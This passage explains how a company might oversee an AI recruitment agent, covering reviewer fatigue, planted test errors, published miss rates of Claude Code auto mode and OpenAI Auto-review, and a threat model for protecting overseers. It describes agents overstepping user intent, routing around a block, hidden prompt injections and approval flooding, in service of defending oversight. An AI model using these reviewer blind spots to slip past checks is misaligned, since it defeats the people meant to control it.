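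Teaching people about the risks doesn't reliably protect them either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had been through AI training, though they might have done even worse without it. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies of medical diagnosis suggest that interventions at the moment of decision improve accuracy more than teaching people about biases beforehand.

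Mitchell and colleagues support breaks and rotation with what is known about fatigue in general. The low catch rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 requests is consistent with limiting session length, but it doesn't show that a break would have restored their attention. Rotation could also let the recruiter alternate between overseeing the agent and screening applications herself, which would give her both rest and practice. The company would need to ensure that whoever takes over from her knows the vacancy.

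### Who gains from approval

Mitchell and colleagues want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's output is approved. They also want employers to replace volume targets with rewards for careful oversight.

The recruiter already has a reason to approve when in doubt, because the hiring manager notices delays but not wrongful rejections. His complaints can harm her less if she reports to someone else, and removing a bonus for filling posts quickly also helps.

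A drawback of separation is that an overseer from another department may not know what a warehouse manager needs. Separation also doesn't reveal her mistakes. Even if she were entirely independent, she could miss half of the wrongful rejections without knowing it.

### Planted test errors

Airports have long had a way of making such mistakes visible. Security officers look at X-ray images of baggage all day and almost never see a real weapon, so many airports use software that projects stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto the images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), this makes targets less rare, gives officers feedback, and lets the airport measure what share each officer catches. At many airports, an officer who falls below the minimum required under EU rules must retrain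 and pass a test before returning to work.

The recruitment company could do the same:

1. Take an old application with a valid certificate and change the personal details.
2. Write a note in the agent's style that says the certificate is missing, and put the rejection in the recruiter's queue.
3. Record whether she stops it. If she approves it, the software discards the email.
4. Tell her the result straight away.

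If an overseer handles 200 requests a day and one is wrongful, adding ten planted errors would raise the share of faulty cases from 0.5% to about 5%. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so planting errors to test her may also improve her performance. That improvement may fade when the tests stop.

A planted error is a good test only if it looks like a real one. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers caught 88% of the projected threats on average. But when 51 officers examined a sample of the images, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In the worst case, officers learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. If they caught all the flawed or unrealistic images because they looked fake, their hit rate on the rest would be only 82%.

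The recruiter's tests would have a similar weakness if every planted error involved a forklift certificate. She would become very good at checking certificates, but the company would not learn whether she notices hidden instructions or a misread career history.

### How much a test result proves

Suppose the recruiter catches 45 of 60 planted errors. Her measured hit rate is 75%, but she might have done better or worse on another 60. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion is the Wilson formula:

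[*H* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k*√(*H*(1 − *H*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *k*²/*n*)

Here *H* is the measured hit rate, *n* is the number of tests and *k* is 1.96. For 45 out of 60, this gives 0.735 ± 0.107, or about 63% to 84%. If the company requires its overseers to catch 70%, it can't yet tell whether she meets the standard. It also can't tell whether a colleague who catches 51 of 60 is really better, because chance could easily produce a difference of six.

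Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take nearly 290 planted errors, or about six working weeks at ten a day. The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that planted errors might be easier to spot than real ones.

### Surveillance and gaming

Tracking review times, override rates and responses to planted errors means recording how an employee works. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse data meant to improve oversight for performance reviews. They also warn of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people are judged by it. A recruiter who knows her employer tracks her review times can leave each file open for three minutes while she reads something else.

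The company has to count false alarms as well as hits, because the easiest way to raise a hit rate is to object more often. Suppose one recruiter stops 75% of the planted errors and 10% of sound rejections, while another stops 90% and 30%. The second looks better on planted errors alone, but she is slightly worse at telling them from sound rejections. Her d′, which measures that ability, is about 1.8, against about 2.0 for the first.

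The company also has to decide how to respond to a poor score. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, rotation or retraining. These are sensible responses to a result as uncertain as 45 out of 60, because they do little harm if the recruiter was merely unlucky. Cutting her pay on the same evidence would often punish bad luck and give her a strong reason to learn what the planted cases look like. The company could tell its recruiters in advance that the tests exist, use individual scores only for support and training, and judge the oversight by the team's combined results.

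### What a second overseer adds

The company could also have two people review the same rejection and stop it if either objects. The EU AI Act requires verification by two people for some uses of biometric identification, but how much a second person adds depends on whether both miss the same errors. If each misses a share *m* of the wrongful rejections, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

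where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one person's misses have nothing to do with the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same cases. Suppose each misses 40%. With independent errors, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28%. In that case, whenever the first recruiter misses an error, the second has a 70% chance of missing it too.

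With the earlier figures of a 0.5% chance of a €10,000 loss, the second review prevents another €12 in losses on average if errors are independent and €6 if they correlate at 0.5, both more than the €2 it costs. For less risky requests, where the chance of the loss is only 0.05%, it prevents €1.20 or €0.60, less than it costs. A second review also adds delays and stops more sound decisions. If each recruiter independently stops 10% of the sound rejections, together they stop 19%.

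As the Bybit theft showed, a second person adds little if both people rely on the same display. The company should have the second recruiter start from the original documents, without seeing whether the first has approved. The company can test whether this makes their checks independent by giving both recruiters the same 60 planted errors. About ten errors should get past both recruiters if their misses are independent, and about 17 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

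The second review can also make both people less careful if each relies on the other. If each person's miss rate rose to 50% and their misses had a correlation of 0.5, then 37.5% of the wrongful rejections would get past both of them, only slightly fewer than one careful recruiter would miss.

These measures give the company 230 reviews a day: 200 requests, ten planted errors and second reviews of the 20 riskiest requests. At three minutes each, the reviews take eleven and a half hours. If the company limits each person to four hours of reviewing a day so that they stay alert, it needs three people. At €2 a review, this costs €460 a day. The company pays these wages, but much of the benefit goes to applicants, who don't know that a reviewer caught a mistake.

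## Using automated reviewers alongside people

With second reviews and planted errors, the company needs three people to handle the agent's requests, nearly all of which are harmless. An automated reviewer could read the requests first. This is a separate program, often an AI model, that permits an agent's action, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

### How an automated reviewer decides

The reviewer replaces the person at the approval gate. It receives each tool call along with a set of rules and part of the session record.

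The simplest automated reviewers check each action against fixed rules, such as blocking any email with more than 50 recipients. These rules are predictable but cover only the cases that someone anticipated. A language model's verdicts are harder to predict, but it can also compare the action with what the user asked for. For example, it could let the agent delete a duplicate record because the hiring manager requested it, and block the same deletion if nobody had.

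The reviewer can escalate an action to the recruiter's queue or block it, in which case the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. For example, if the reviewer blocks a single email to all 390 rejected applicants because every address would be visible, the agent could send 390 separate emails without involving the recruiter. Blocking saves her time, but if the reviewer wrongly blocks a legitimate step, she may not learn that the agent left it undone.

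### Claude Code's auto mode

The reviewer that caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers is part of Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) and its current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, describe how it works:

1. When the agent opens a file or web page, a separate program scans the text for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent but still passes the text on.
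2. When the agent proposes an action, the software first applies the user's own rules (allow, ask or deny). Most file reading, and most editing inside the project folder, then goes ahead without review.
3. For everything else, a model answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
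5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or most tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

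Users cannot change the limits of three and 20, and approving the action in question switches auto mode back on. If the reviewer's false alarms were independent and rare, three in a row would almost never happen by chance, so such a run probably has a lasting cause. Anthropic says the usual cause is that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

Returning to manual approval also requires someone to be available to give it. In March 2026, an unattended session ended when it reached the limit. But under the current documentation, an unattended run with no way to ask for approval continues without the blocked action. A company that leaves an agent running overnight this way therefore can't rely on repeated blocks to bring in a person.

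### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from employees' work) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both decisions | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second decision removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

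The 17% miss rate is the most relevant, because it comes from real sessions in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted. It is also the least certain, because it represents only about nine misses out of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% (Wilson). An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any overstepping that nobody noticed.

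In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if a hiring manager writes "clear out the old applications", he might only want them out of his inbox, but the reviewer could let the agent delete them from the database.

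Anthropic has since changed the reviewer and its default model, so the March figures may no longer apply. In a later exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the company gave the reviewer more facts about the systems it was protecting. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so it is less likely that the company had only fixed the known cases.

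An outside test produced a far worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 scenarios with ambiguous instructions about running software systems. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which skip the reviewer. The scenarios were deliberately unclear, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. But the result does show that the reviewer's effectiveness depends heavily on which actions the company exempts. If the company treated status changes in the candidate database as routine edits, the reviewer would never check a change of an applicant's status to "rejected".

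### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI has a comparable system for its coding agent, Codex, which works in a sandbox that restricts which files and networks it can reach. A second Codex agent, Auto-review, examines only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

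On artificial test cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that were not serious enough to block.

Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's Auto-review also reads results from the agent's tools. It can look up missing facts itself, according to its product documentation (*Auto-review*). It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

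Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the company's latest models, so we can learn little from the test about what auto mode adds.

The results for OpenAI's model are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, though the sandbox may account for some of the reduction. OpenAI had updated Auto-review before its competitor published these figures.

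### Why most alerts are false

A reviewer can rarely be wrong about harmless actions and still produce mostly false alarms, because there are so many harmless actions. With *p*, H and F again standing for the share of harmful actions, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*p* × H / [*p* × H + (1 − *p*) × F]

Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the reviewer catches 89% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It catches 89 harmful actions and flags about 500 harmless ones. Of its roughly 590 alerts, only 15% are real, and 11 harmful actions pass. The result changes with the number of harmful actions:

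| Harmful actions in 100,000 | Alerts | Share that are real | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,385 | 64% | 110 |
| 100 | about 590 | 15% | 11 |
| 10 | about 510 | 2% | 1 |

The recruitment agent makes 100,000 tool calls in about 42 vacancies, or roughly 2,400 per vacancy. If the reviewer escalates every alert, the recruiter gets 14 per vacancy, two of them real. Checking them at three minutes each takes her 42 minutes, whereas checking all 2,400 calls at that pace would take 120 hours. The reviewer misses about one harmful action for every four vacancies.

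The human reviewer's task also changes, because about one in seven of the actions flagged for her is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. This should help her stay attentive. But the harmless actions in her queue are the ones that looked suspicious, so they are harder to tell from the harmful ones. She will also get used to false alarms, since about one in five runs of ten alerts contains no harmful action.

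If she can release anything the reviewer stopped, she will let some harmful actions through by mistake. If she recognises 80% of the 89 real alerts, she releases the other 18 harmful actions, and the total that go ahead rises from 11 to 29. The company could reduce this risk by letting her release some kinds of action only after she has opened the original document, and by not letting her release others at all. In auto mode, for example, the user can't clear an action that the reviewer classifies as leaking data by approving it in the conversation. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

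To make half of the alerts real, the company would need to cut F from 0.5% to about 0.09% without missing more harmful actions. That is difficult because, in Anthropic's table, fewer false alerts come with more misses. At the March rates, the first decision alone would produce about 8,600 alerts, 1% of them real, and miss seven harmful actions. Both decisions together would produce about 480 alerts, 17% of them real, and miss 17 harmful actions.

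### What an automated reviewer cannot see

An automated reviewer's attention does not fade over a shift, and it can examine actions that no person would have time to check. In tests reported in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model typically took about three seconds to decide on a command. These are strong reasons to use automated reviewers for actions that would otherwise run unchecked.

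Automated reviewers don't tire, but they can still lack necessary information. Wu and colleagues give the example of a command for deleting temporary files that runs instructions stored in another file. In one project those instructions delete only temporary files, while in another they delete the source code. A reviewer that sees only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

Wu and colleagues gave an agent 682 tasks that could cause harm. Without any reviewer, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With each of five reviewers that judged actions from text, including auto mode, the figure was between 14.8% and 18.8%. They then built a reviewer that runs each command in a closed test environment, looks at what changed and reverses the changes if it rejects them. This cut the figure to 6.7%.

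In a second test, each dangerous task had a harmless version that used the same command. The reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it could not see the command's effects, but only 1% when it could. Stricter instructions would not have solved the problem, because the reviewer lacked the information to tell the two versions apart.

The researchers tested their own system and ran each task only once. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the figures don't measure Anthropic's standard product. The method cannot undo a sent email, so the test environment has to keep the agent's messages from leaving.

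The recruitment company could run the agent on a copy of its database and hold back all outgoing email. The reviewer would then detect if the agent changed 400 records when it should have changed 38. The reviewer still could not determine whether a rejection was deserved, because a wrongful rejection changes the database in the same way as a correct one.

For that, the reviewer needs evidence that the agent could not read the forklift certificate. Anthropic's design removes tool results, so the reviewer would not see that the text extraction had returned nothing. OpenAI's design could show the reviewer the empty result, but could also expose the reviewer to an instruction hidden in a CV. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands.

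The company can avoid part of this dilemma by giving the reviewer facts without the applicant's words. Its own software could send the reviewer a fixed-format message such as "file present, no readable text". Claude Code already lets companies attach such information to a tool result for the reviewer to read.

The agent and its reviewer may also share weaknesses, especially if they run on related models. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models can favour outputs like their own when judging. If both models mistake a foreign certificate for a minor qualification when screening job applicants, the second check adds little.

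### When the check makes people less careful

People may also review work less closely when they know that software has already checked it. In one experiment, programmers felt sure of defective code after it had passed automatic tests. This suggests that the risk is real, although the experiment did not include an automated reviewer.

The harm from this depends on the kind of error. Suppose the recruiter catches 60% of harmful actions on her own but only 20% once she relies on the reviewer, and that her misses are independent of the reviewer's. For actions like leaking data, where the reviewer catches 89%, the two together catch 91%, so the company is much better off despite her inattention. For wrongful rejections, the reviewer might catch only 10%. Together they would catch 28%, less than half of what she caught alone.

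The company should therefore tell its recruiters which errors the reviewer can detect. A label such as "checked for data leaks and bulk deletions" is safer than "checked", which could lead recruiters to think someone has assessed the rejection.

### What people still have to do

People have to write the reviewer's rules, whatever the law requires. In auto mode, a company can specify which systems it trusts, what the reviewer should block and which exceptions it should make. Anthropic's default rules are mostly about software, so a recruitment company would have to write its own.

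If the hiring manager tells the agent "don't send rejections until I've read them", the reviewer treats this as a reason to block. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A fixed "ask" rule on the tool that sends the batch doesn't depend on the conversation, and it applies before the reviewer does.

People also have to decide hard cases, and the recruiter is not always the right person. Only the hiring manager knows what he meant by "clear out the old applications", so that question should go to him. The recruiter should judge whether a deletion would harm applicants. To do that, she needs to see the records concerned, not just the name of the rule that the action broke, which is all Claude Code gives in most sessions. If she overrules a block, her approval should be narrow. In Codex, an approval covers a single retry of the exact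 action, and Auto-review can still refuse it.

Someone also has to check the actions the reviewer allowed, because its misses trigger no alert. In the example with 100,000 actions, about 99,400 go ahead without an alert, and 11 of these are harmful. A random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 11. Suppose the company suspects that the misses are among the roughly 1,600 rejections for missing documents. If all 11 are, a sample of 500 from that group has a 98% chance of including at least one. If the suspicion is wrong, the sample will include none, so the company should also draw some cases at random from all the allowed actions.

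Finally, the company has to audit the reviewer. Planted test errors work here too, and are easier to use than with people because the company can run them all in one afternoon. If the reviewer catches about 89% of them, some 150 test cases are enough to measure its hit rate to within five percentage points. The company also needs a set of harmless actions to measure false alarms. It should repeat both tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the company changes its rules. The planted errors should come from the company's own recruitment work, because a reviewer that flags a dangerous software command may still permit the rejection of an applicant whose certificate nobody has read.

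## Protecting the oversight system from attack

The recruiter and the automated reviewer can stop a harmful action only if the approval gate works the way the company set it up. An attacker who gets into the recruiter's account can approve the agent's actions himself, so he doesn't need to deceive her.

### Why overseers are targets

An overseer has more authority than the agent. The recruitment agent can draft a rejection, but only the recruiter can release it. She can also restore records, pause the agent and perhaps change the rules on what needs approval. An applicant who hides an instruction in his CV may gain some control of the agent, but he still needs the recruiter to approve its request. If he had her login, he could approve the request himself, and the log would show that she had approved it.

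Ditz and colleagues warn that insecure oversight can increase the risks of using an AI system, because it gives attackers new ways into the system. They mention criminals seeking a ransom and foreign governments attacking critical infrastructure. The recruitment company probably has more to fear from thieves who want applicants' personal data or from someone who wants a particular person hired.

### The German threat model

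Threat modelling is a standard method in computer security. Analysts draw a diagram of a system, list what an attacker could do to it, choose countermeasures and check for gaps. Ditz and colleagues apply the method to human oversight by treating oversight as if it were a computer application.

Their diagram has six parts. At the recruitment company, these would be the users (the hiring manager and the applicants), the agent, the recruiter, the software she works with, her superior, and, if the company has one, an outside advisory board that issues guidelines. Only the recruiter is directly connected to all the others, so a problem in any of them can reach her.

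A privilege boundary is a line in the diagram where authority changes. It usually separates people or programs with different technical rights, but Ditz and colleagues also count the right to intervene. They draw five boundaries: between the users and the agent, the users and the recruiter, the agent and the recruiter, the recruiter and her superior, and the recruiter and the advisory board. At each one, the company has to check who is sending a message and what the sender may do. For example, the agent may send the recruiter a request but must not be able to send an approval. The boundary with the superior is easy to overlook, but if the head of personnel can log in as an administrator and change any decision, that account needs at least as much protection as the recruiter's.

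The next part of the model is a list of assets, the things worth protecting. Two are concrete: the overseer's login details and the users' data. Three come from ordinary computer security: confidentiality, integrity (data and software are correct) and availability (the system works when people need it). The last four are the conditions of effective oversight, which are knowledge, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Adding these four is the model's most useful step, because an ordinary security review would cover a stolen password but could easily miss a recruiter who uses her own password under threat.

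To find threats, Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE, an established checklist of six classes:

| Threat class | Example at the recruitment company | Condition it damages |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Someone logs in as the recruiter | Self-control, because her account acts without her |
| Tampering | Someone alters the data behind her screen | Knowledge |
| Deniable actions | She approves a candidate for money and erases the log entry | Fitting intentions (self-control if she acts under threat) |
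| Disclosure | An outsider learns which decisions she checks | None directly, but it helps with other attacks |
| Denial of service | Her dashboard goes down while the agent keeps working | Knowledge and causal power |
| Excess authority | The agent's account gains the right to overwrite her decisions | Causal power |

The model is conceptual, as Ditz and colleagues worked out the threats from a diagram and did not attack a working system. They propose what they call a minimal set of six kinds of defence: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about software components, training and simulated attacks. They did not measure how well any of these works and say that future research should. Their list omits other defences that the company needs, such as two-person approval and logs that reveal whether they have been altered.

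### Keeping the recruiter's login away from the agent

The agent reads text from strangers, so the company should assume that an applicant will eventually control some of what it does. That applicant may then be able to read or use anything the agent can. The recruiter therefore needs her own account, on a computer where the agent doesn't run. Her login codes and password-reset messages should go to a phone or inbox that the agent can't access.

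Kodathala and colleagues explain that a secret stored on the agent's own machine adds no independent protection against whoever controls the agent. They compare this to someone typing both her password and a one-time code into the same fake web page, where the two together protect her no better than one. Ditz and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could itself become the attacker, which is another reason to keep the secret off the agent's machine.

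A separate phone is not always worth the trouble, however. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, approving on a phone gave no measurable advantage over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine. By their analysis, the phone matters when an attacker has taken over the whole machine. Using a phone also adds time. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, found that confirming a login on a phone took nearly eight seconds on average. At that rate, the recruiter would spend about 27 minutes a day confirming all 200 requests, but less than three minutes confirming only the 20 riskiest.

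The login also has to withstand phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering her details on a fake site. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an email that seems to come from a clinic's IT support. A passkey prevents this kind of theft:

1. When the recruiter registers, her phone creates two matching keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the website stores the public key.
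2. At each login, the website sends a new random number.
3. The phone signs this number together with the address of the site that asked for it.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

If the recruiter opens a fake site, the signature contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it, and she has no password to give away. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urges all organisations to plan a move to this type of login, which it describes as the only widely available kind that resists phishing.

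A passkey doesn't protect a computer once the recruiter has logged in. Ditz and colleagues, using the example of an eye clinic, point out that patients may be alone in a room with the doctor's computer, and they suggest that clinics forbid this. Candidates waiting for an interview could also be left alone with the recruiter's computer. Its screen should lock itself quickly, and the most serious approvals should require the passkey again.

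### What repeated login requests show

Many companies confirm logins with a prompt on the employee's phone, and attackers have learned to exploit this. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) describes how someone with a stolen password can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time. The employee may eventually approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or because she assumes it is genuine.

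Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every further request had the same independent chance, a user would accept at least one of three requests about 3% of the time, and at least one of 100 requests 63% of the time. People may become more suspicious after the first few requests, or more worn down, so these numbers only illustrate why a limit on the number of requests helps.

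Number matching is the usual countermeasure. The login screen shows a number, and the employee must type it into her phone. If she didn't start the login, she can't see the number, so she can't approve by accident however many prompts arrive. Weinert states that number matching, together with details such as the location of the login, "eliminated" these attacks in studies with Microsoft's customers. Microsoft published no figures to support this claim about its own product, but the mechanism makes it plausible. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reported that Microsoft later made number matching mandatory for these prompts. CISA still considers it an interim measure because, according to the agency's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA*, it resists floods of prompts but is vulnerable to phishing.

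Making people type the number matters. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) tested a weaker version in which 65 people only compared a code on the phone with one on the login screen and then tapped "approve" or "deny". In half of each person's 24 logins, the codes differed, indicating an attack. Participants approved 97% of the genuine logins but also 49.6% of the attacks, taking about eight seconds in either case.

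In signal detection theory, these averages correspond to a *d′* of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 0.9, which means the participants could tell the two kinds of login apart moderately well but leaned strongly towards approving. Half of the logins were attacks and nobody had a real account to lose, so their error rate doesn't predict how often people would err at work. But the experiment shows that people often skip a check when the software lets them, which is another reason to ask the recruiter a question she can answer only by opening the applicant's file.

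Number matching can protect the recruiter's login, but it does less for the agent's approval requests. A login prompt is suspicious if she hasn't tried to log in, but the agent sends requests all day, and a harmful one arrives through the same channel as the other 200.

### Limiting approval requests

The threat model's denial-of-service class covers overloaded computers and networks. An attacker can also overload the recruiter, in which case the condition at risk is self-control. Kodathala and colleagues propose four limits on requests:

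- a maximum rate
- a cap on how many can wait at once
- merging of duplicates
- a lockout for a requester after repeated refusals

They found no limit on floods within a single run in any of the seven agent frameworks where they could measure this. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), which describes a prototype for protecting an agent's signing keys, acknowledges the same gap and plans a cap for each session.

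Limits alone don't solve the problem. With all four limits in place, flooding still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time against the simulated approver that Kodathala and colleagues used. They didn't test people, so the rate against human approvers could be higher or lower.

The company can also save the recruiter's attention by filtering out trivial requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, with one harmful action in a stream of routine ones. When the system sent her 88% of the routine actions, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after 50 of them. When it sent her only 26%, the harmful action never got through until the stream reached about 100 actions. By about 250, it got through roughly 80% of the time under either policy. The exact thresholds depend on the simulation's assumptions about fatigue, but the result means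 that this filtering improves security as well as convenience.

When a company caps approval requests, any above the cap must wait or fail. If the software ran them without approval, a flood of requests would disable oversight. The company should also reserve room in the queue for serious actions, and its own software, not the agent, should decide which actions are serious. Microsoft does something similar with suspicious login prompts, which employees see only when they open the app. Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks* reports that this has held back more than 6 million notifications.

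A flood of requests is also a warning sign. CISA advises companies to investigate refused login prompts, since a prompt appears only after someone has entered the right password. The recruitment agent normally sends about 25 requests an hour. If it sends 40 in ten minutes, the software should hold them and alert someone other than the recruiter, who is already busy.

### When no overseer answers

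If the agent goes ahead whenever nobody responds, an attacker can remove oversight just by crashing the recruiter's dashboard. If the system instead refuses the action by default, the same attack only causes a delay. Phone login prompts already work this way. Jubur and colleagues note that an unanswered prompt expires after between 30 seconds and a few minutes, and the system then denies the login. For a rejection email, the company could give the recruiter a full working day to respond.

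Refusal has a drawback, though, because an attacker who can't get anything approved might settle for stopping the company from hiring. Ditz and colleagues recommend monitoring network traffic and filtering out malicious requests. Running the approval system separately from the public page where applicants upload their CVs would also help, so that an attack on that page doesn't take both down. The recruiter needs a deputy with a separate login.

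In some settings it is unclear whether refusing is safer. The eye clinic's scanner still works when the network is down, so doctors could do emergency examinations without effective oversight. Someone has to decide in advance whether a patient is better off with an unsupervised examination or with none.

### Tampering and disclosure

An attacker who alters what the recruiter sees deprives her of accurate information, even though her controls still work. Trusted software that generates the display protects her against a false account from the agent, but that software can also contain altered code, as in the Bybit theft. Ditz and colleagues recommend keeping a list of all software components and their origins, so that a company can quickly find out whether its approval screen contains a compromised one. They also recommend encrypting traffic, because attackers can read and change unencrypted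 messages fairly easily.

Encryption and strict access rights also help keep information secret, such as which files the recruiter checks and which contain planted test errors. If the recruiter checks files only after the agent has finished a batch, the company can wait until then to draw its random sample, so that nobody can leak the selection beforehand.

### Logs that reveal alteration

Without a reliable log, a recruiter who took money to approve a candidate could deny it, and an honest recruiter could not prove that someone else had used her account. The company should therefore keep both the agent and the recruiter from writing to the log directly. The gateway that executes the tool calls can write the entries and store them on a separate machine.

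An administrator will usually still be able to edit that machine, so the log should also show whether anyone has changed it. A chain of hashes does this. A hash is a digital fingerprint, like the one that ties an approval to the exact action. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here is an example with invented, shortened fingerprints:

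| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14 Agent requests rejection of applicant 212 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:16 Recruiter approves | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 09:16 Gateway sends email | a94b | 3d07 |

If an administrator changes entry 2 to "Recruiter refuses", its fingerprint becomes, say, 51c8, which doesn't match the a94b stored with entry 3. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

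The administrator could also recalculate all the later fingerprints. To prevent this, the company can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening. If the auditor holds 3d07 for Monday, the administrator cannot in practice produce an altered log that ends in the same fingerprint (real ones are far longer than four characters).

A chain reveals a change but can't restore the original, so the company also needs a backup. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. For approvals, a signature from the recruiter's phone is better evidence, because an administrator without her private key can't forge it. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent frameworks and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. A valid signature proves only that the recruiter's phone approved the action, not that the display showed her the right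 details.

### Authority that nobody should hold alone

An agent can end up with too much authority even without an attack. If the agent resets the recruiter's corrections on its next run, someone probably gave it general permission to edit records. The database should let only an overseer change a status that an overseer has set. The company should also periodically remove any permissions that the agent's tasks no longer require.

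Some actions are too dangerous to leave to one overseer. These include deleting candidate records in bulk, giving the agent new tools, changing the approval rules and switching off the log. The last two would disable other defences, so an attacker with one stolen login would probably try them first. With two-person approval, the gateway holds such an action until two different people have approved it with their own passkeys.

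A two-approval rule has a loophole if one administrator can create overseer accounts, because that person could supply both approvals. Creating an account must therefore also require two people. Any single overseer should be able to tighten the agent's limits, but loosening them should require two.

As with missed errors, a second person adds less protection if one attack can succeed against both. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per year of taking over each overseer's account. If the two risks are independent, the chance of the attacker taking over both is 0.04%. But the same fake email may reach both people. If the second falls for it half the time when the first does, the chance is 1%. Passkeys help because they stop the theft of both people's login details, however convincing the email is.

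### Bribery and coercion

A bribed recruiter uses her own login on her own phone, and her approvals look normal. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy, a BBC reporter, describes an attempt to bribe him. In July 2025, someone claiming to represent the criminal group Medusa offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, and later raised the offer to 25%. Tidy played along on a senior editor's advice. When he stalled, his phone began receiving login requests, about one a minute. He called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access as a precaution and later restored it with extra protection.

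The BBC could do without one reporter's access for a while. If the recruitment company cut off its only overseer's access, nobody could review the agent's requests, so this precaution works only if there is also a deputy and requests are refused by default. Tidy had also planned to wait from Sunday until Monday before consulting the security experts. A company should give its overseers a phone number that someone answers at weekends.

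Ditz and colleagues recommend training people to recognise undue influence, setting rules for disclosing conflicts of interest, establishing a procedure for reporting threats and giving whistleblowers a secure channel. A recruiter is more likely to have a conflict of interest because a cousin has applied for a job than because criminals have contacted her. If she discloses the relationship, a colleague can handle the application.

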